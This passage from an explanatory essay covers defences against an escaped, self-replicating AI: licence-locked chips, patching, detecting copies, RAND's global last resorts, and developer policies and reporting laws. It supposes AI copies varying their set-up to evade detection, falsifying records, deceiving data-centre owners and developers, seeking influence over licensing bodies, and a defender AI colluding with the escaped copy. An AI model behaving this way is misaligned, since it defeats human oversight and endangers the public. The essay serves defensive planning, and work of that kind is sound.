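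A stricter approach would build the check into the chip. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. This could stop both new copies and those already running, because their chips would stop working when the licence ran out. But chips already in use without such a lock would keep working, and the think tank says existing versions of the technology need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to require the lock. The body that issued the licences could switch off many computers in lawful use, so an AI would have a strong reason to gain influence over it.

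### Repairing flaws and noticing copies

Patching, or repairing flaws in software, can stop an AI from breaking into machines to copy itself onto them. AI can help with the repairs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets an attacking AI against a defending one, and reports that this improves the success rate of repairs.

A superintelligence would probably defeat ordinary patching by finding flaws that nobody else knew about. Mathematical proof is a stronger defense. In 2009 researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. No amount of intelligence can break a correct proof, but an attacker could look for a mistake in the specification, a weakness in the hardware or a person with the password. The seL4 core is also small, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and most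 of the world's software has no such proof.

If an AI does get in, defenders may be able to detect its copy. Air and colleagues list the signs as large file transfers, unusual processor use, new programs for running models, and network scanning. In their experiments, each copy had a somewhat different set-up, so defenders couldn't rely on one fixed pattern to find them, as they often do with ordinary viruses.

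Electricity use is harder to disguise. If each accelerator draws 700 watts, 63 of them draw about 44 kilowatts, as much as several dozen American homes. That would stand out in an office, but it is less than 0.05 per cent of the power used by a 100-megawatt data centre. A meter also doesn't show which program is using the power. The operator would have to know which customer was supposed to be using each accelerator and check that the records were accurate. A superintelligence could try to falsify those records, but a technician could still disconnect the machine by hand.

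### How long removal has taken

The worm Conficker appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the Windows flaw it first used, yet it still infected millions of computers. Early versions checked 250 web addresses a day for new instructions. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet names formed a group to register those addresses first. A later version could choose from 50,000 addresses a day, under the domains of more than 100 countries, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block them.

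This largely stopped the worm's creators from using the infected machines, but it didn't remove the worm. Researchers at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected, six years after the group had cut them off from the worm's creators. National centres for helping people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

Conficker's copies needed orders from outside, so blocking those orders made them nearly harmless. A copy of a capable AI can decide its own next steps, so blocking outside orders would do much less. Defenders would have to rely on cleaning up infected machines, which went badly with Conficker. But Conficker could sit unnoticed on an old office computer for years, while a capable AI would need several expensive accelerators, whose owner would soon investigate the unexplained use.

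The Mirai malware appeared in 2016 and spread to cameras, home routers and other devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 of them. In October that year, an attack using Mirai made Twitter, Netflix and other large sites hard to reach for much of a day. Restarting a device removed Mirai from its memory, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if it kept the same password.

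The FBI traced the Mirai botnet to three young men, who pleaded guilty in 2017. One of them had already published the code, and other people's variants were still attacking networks in 2025. Arresting the first user of an open-weight AI would have the same limitation, since anyone else with the weights could run it again.

### Why no single switch would work

Once copies run on machines with different owners, each owner can turn off only some of them. The few copies that defenders miss can then replace most of those deleted. Suppose that on day 15 of the growth example with 10,000 machines, defenders delete 99% of the copies but leave the machines open to attack. Ten days later, the population would be back to its previous size. Removal lasts only if defenders also block the copies' way of getting in, or keep finding copies so quickly that the reproduction number stays below one.

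A very large model is much easier to locate than a small one, because most places with enough accelerators to run it are data centres with known owners, addresses and power lines. Cutting the power would stop any copy running there, however intelligent it was.

Shutting down the data centre that runs a superintelligence is probably the strongest outside defence against it, because this relies on physical limits. People would still have to decide to do it, and they might hesitate if the data centre also serves hospitals and banks, or is in a country that benefits from the AI's work. The AI might also convince the data centre's owner that it is an ordinary customer. Small helper models on other machines could survive the shutdown, though they would have lost the system that planned for them.

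### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) looks for measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might be able to take quickly by itself if local measures were not enough. The paper assumes that an AI has spread or is about to spread around the world, and that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government.

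| Option | Intended effect | Side effects | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | An electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground | Widespread damage to power and communications, and possible nuclear retaliation | Buildings shield computers, and global coverage takes many warheads |
| Shutting down the internet | Copies can't spread or coordinate | Disrupts finance, public safety and essential services | The internet has too many routes, and existing copies keep running |
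| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | People may be unable to stop the programs afterwards | The AI may be able to destroy them |
| "Hunter/killer" AI | Finds the rogue AI's copies and deletes them | People may lose control of the hunter too | It may need as much freedom as its target |

One nuclear explosion produces a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse about tenfold. Large data centres may therefore be better protected than much of what people rely on, and an attack could leave the AI in a better position than its opponents. The attack would also look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear war.

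Vermeer thinks the system that turns website names into numerical addresses may be the easiest part of the internet to attack. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. If those servers went down, most look-ups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would mean dealing with satellites, private networks, more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables.

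Closing just the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This might do more against a large AI than Vermeer's overall conclusion suggests. If the closures slowed connections a hundredfold, sending a large model's weights would take weeks instead of hours. An agent that consists of a few text files would still take little time to send. People would also have to organise the clean-up without a working internet.

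Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. Vermeer did not study local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or isolating parts of a network, but expects them to be important.

A government would also need to know what was attacking it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. In a real crisis, a government might blame another country in that first week and lose the cooperation it needed to switch off servers there.

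### Using AI against AI

In August 2003 someone released Welchia, a worm that spread to remove another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. It produced so much traffic that it disrupted networks, including one shared by the US Navy and Marine Corps. Vermeer suggests building an off switch into digital vermin to avoid lasting trouble, but notes that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

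A defending AI would have one substantial advantage in that it could use whole data centres openly, while an escaped AI might have to collect machines one by one and fight for each. That advantage depends on money and law, and it would shrink if the escaped AI could rent or buy what it needed.

The defender might still not be capable enough. If a laboratory's superintelligence escaped, the laboratory would presumably still have the original weights and could run an equally capable defender, but that defender would have the same dispositions as the escaped copy and might help it instead. A different, weaker model might be easier to trust but less likely to win. Vermeer thinks it may be impossible to have a defender that is both capable enough and under human control.

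People need to trust a defending AI less if they give it work they can check. It could write a proof that a program is free of a certain flaw, and a simple program could verify the proof. It could also list suspicious machines for technicians to inspect. But people would have little time to check its work while it chased a replicating system across thousands of computers at machine speed.

The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which is optimistic about designing practical safeguards for US infrastructure against a superintelligence. The essay notes that such safeguards, if they worked, would also protect people from a state or company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power, which solving alignment alone would not do.

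### Thresholds that once covered replication

Developers' policies can determine which defences are in place before a superintelligence exists. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to stronger safeguards for any model that showed early signs of self-replication. The threshold was success at 50% of a set of listed tasks. Anthropic would then have to protect the model's weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. It also promised to pause if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put safeguards in place.

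Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced this trigger with a checkpoint that a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The company considered this an early sign of automated AI research and of other abilities that might deserve similar attention, such as autonomous replication. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more testing and planning, and Anthropic aimed to have the stronger security at least nearly ready by then. A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the change unsettling and objected that Anthropic had not explained it.

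Version 3.0, in February 2026, went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, though it did not lower any that were already in place. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every leading developer, and that if one paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace. That is a serious argument against promising to act alone, but it isn't a reason to leave replication off a list of dangerous abilities.

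Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, which a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists as the latest. The policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and one for automated research. The ability to self-replicate could be relevant to the last two, but it doesn't trigger any threshold by itself. For AI that automates research, the policy recommends security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, but it would delay its own work if it clearly had the lead and couldn't make a strong case for safety.

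In April 2025, OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. According to Air and colleagues, the company moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so a model's ability to replicate no longer holds up its release. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The research category covers abilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet all of those conditions.

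A model can copy itself onto an undefended test machine without being very dangerous, so the 2023 trigger may have been set too low. But the steep rise in success from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test is the kind of change a trigger is meant to catch, and nobody is required to respond to it if replication is only a research category. A superintelligence would pass any such threshold, and a company's policy can't control an AI that has already escaped.

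### What developers must report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

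The difference in deadlines could matter a lot. In the 10,000-machine example, one copy becomes about 15 in three days and 8,900 in fifteen.

The definition of an incident may matter more. California's law covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI that quietly copied itself to a rented server and hurt nobody could count only as a case of such deception, and might not count at all.

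Both laws rely on a developer that knows what has happened and can be fined for hiding it. If escaped AIs built the superintelligence on machines they rented, there would be no such developer. The hosting company might be the first to notice, but neither law requires it to report a customer that turns out to be an AI.
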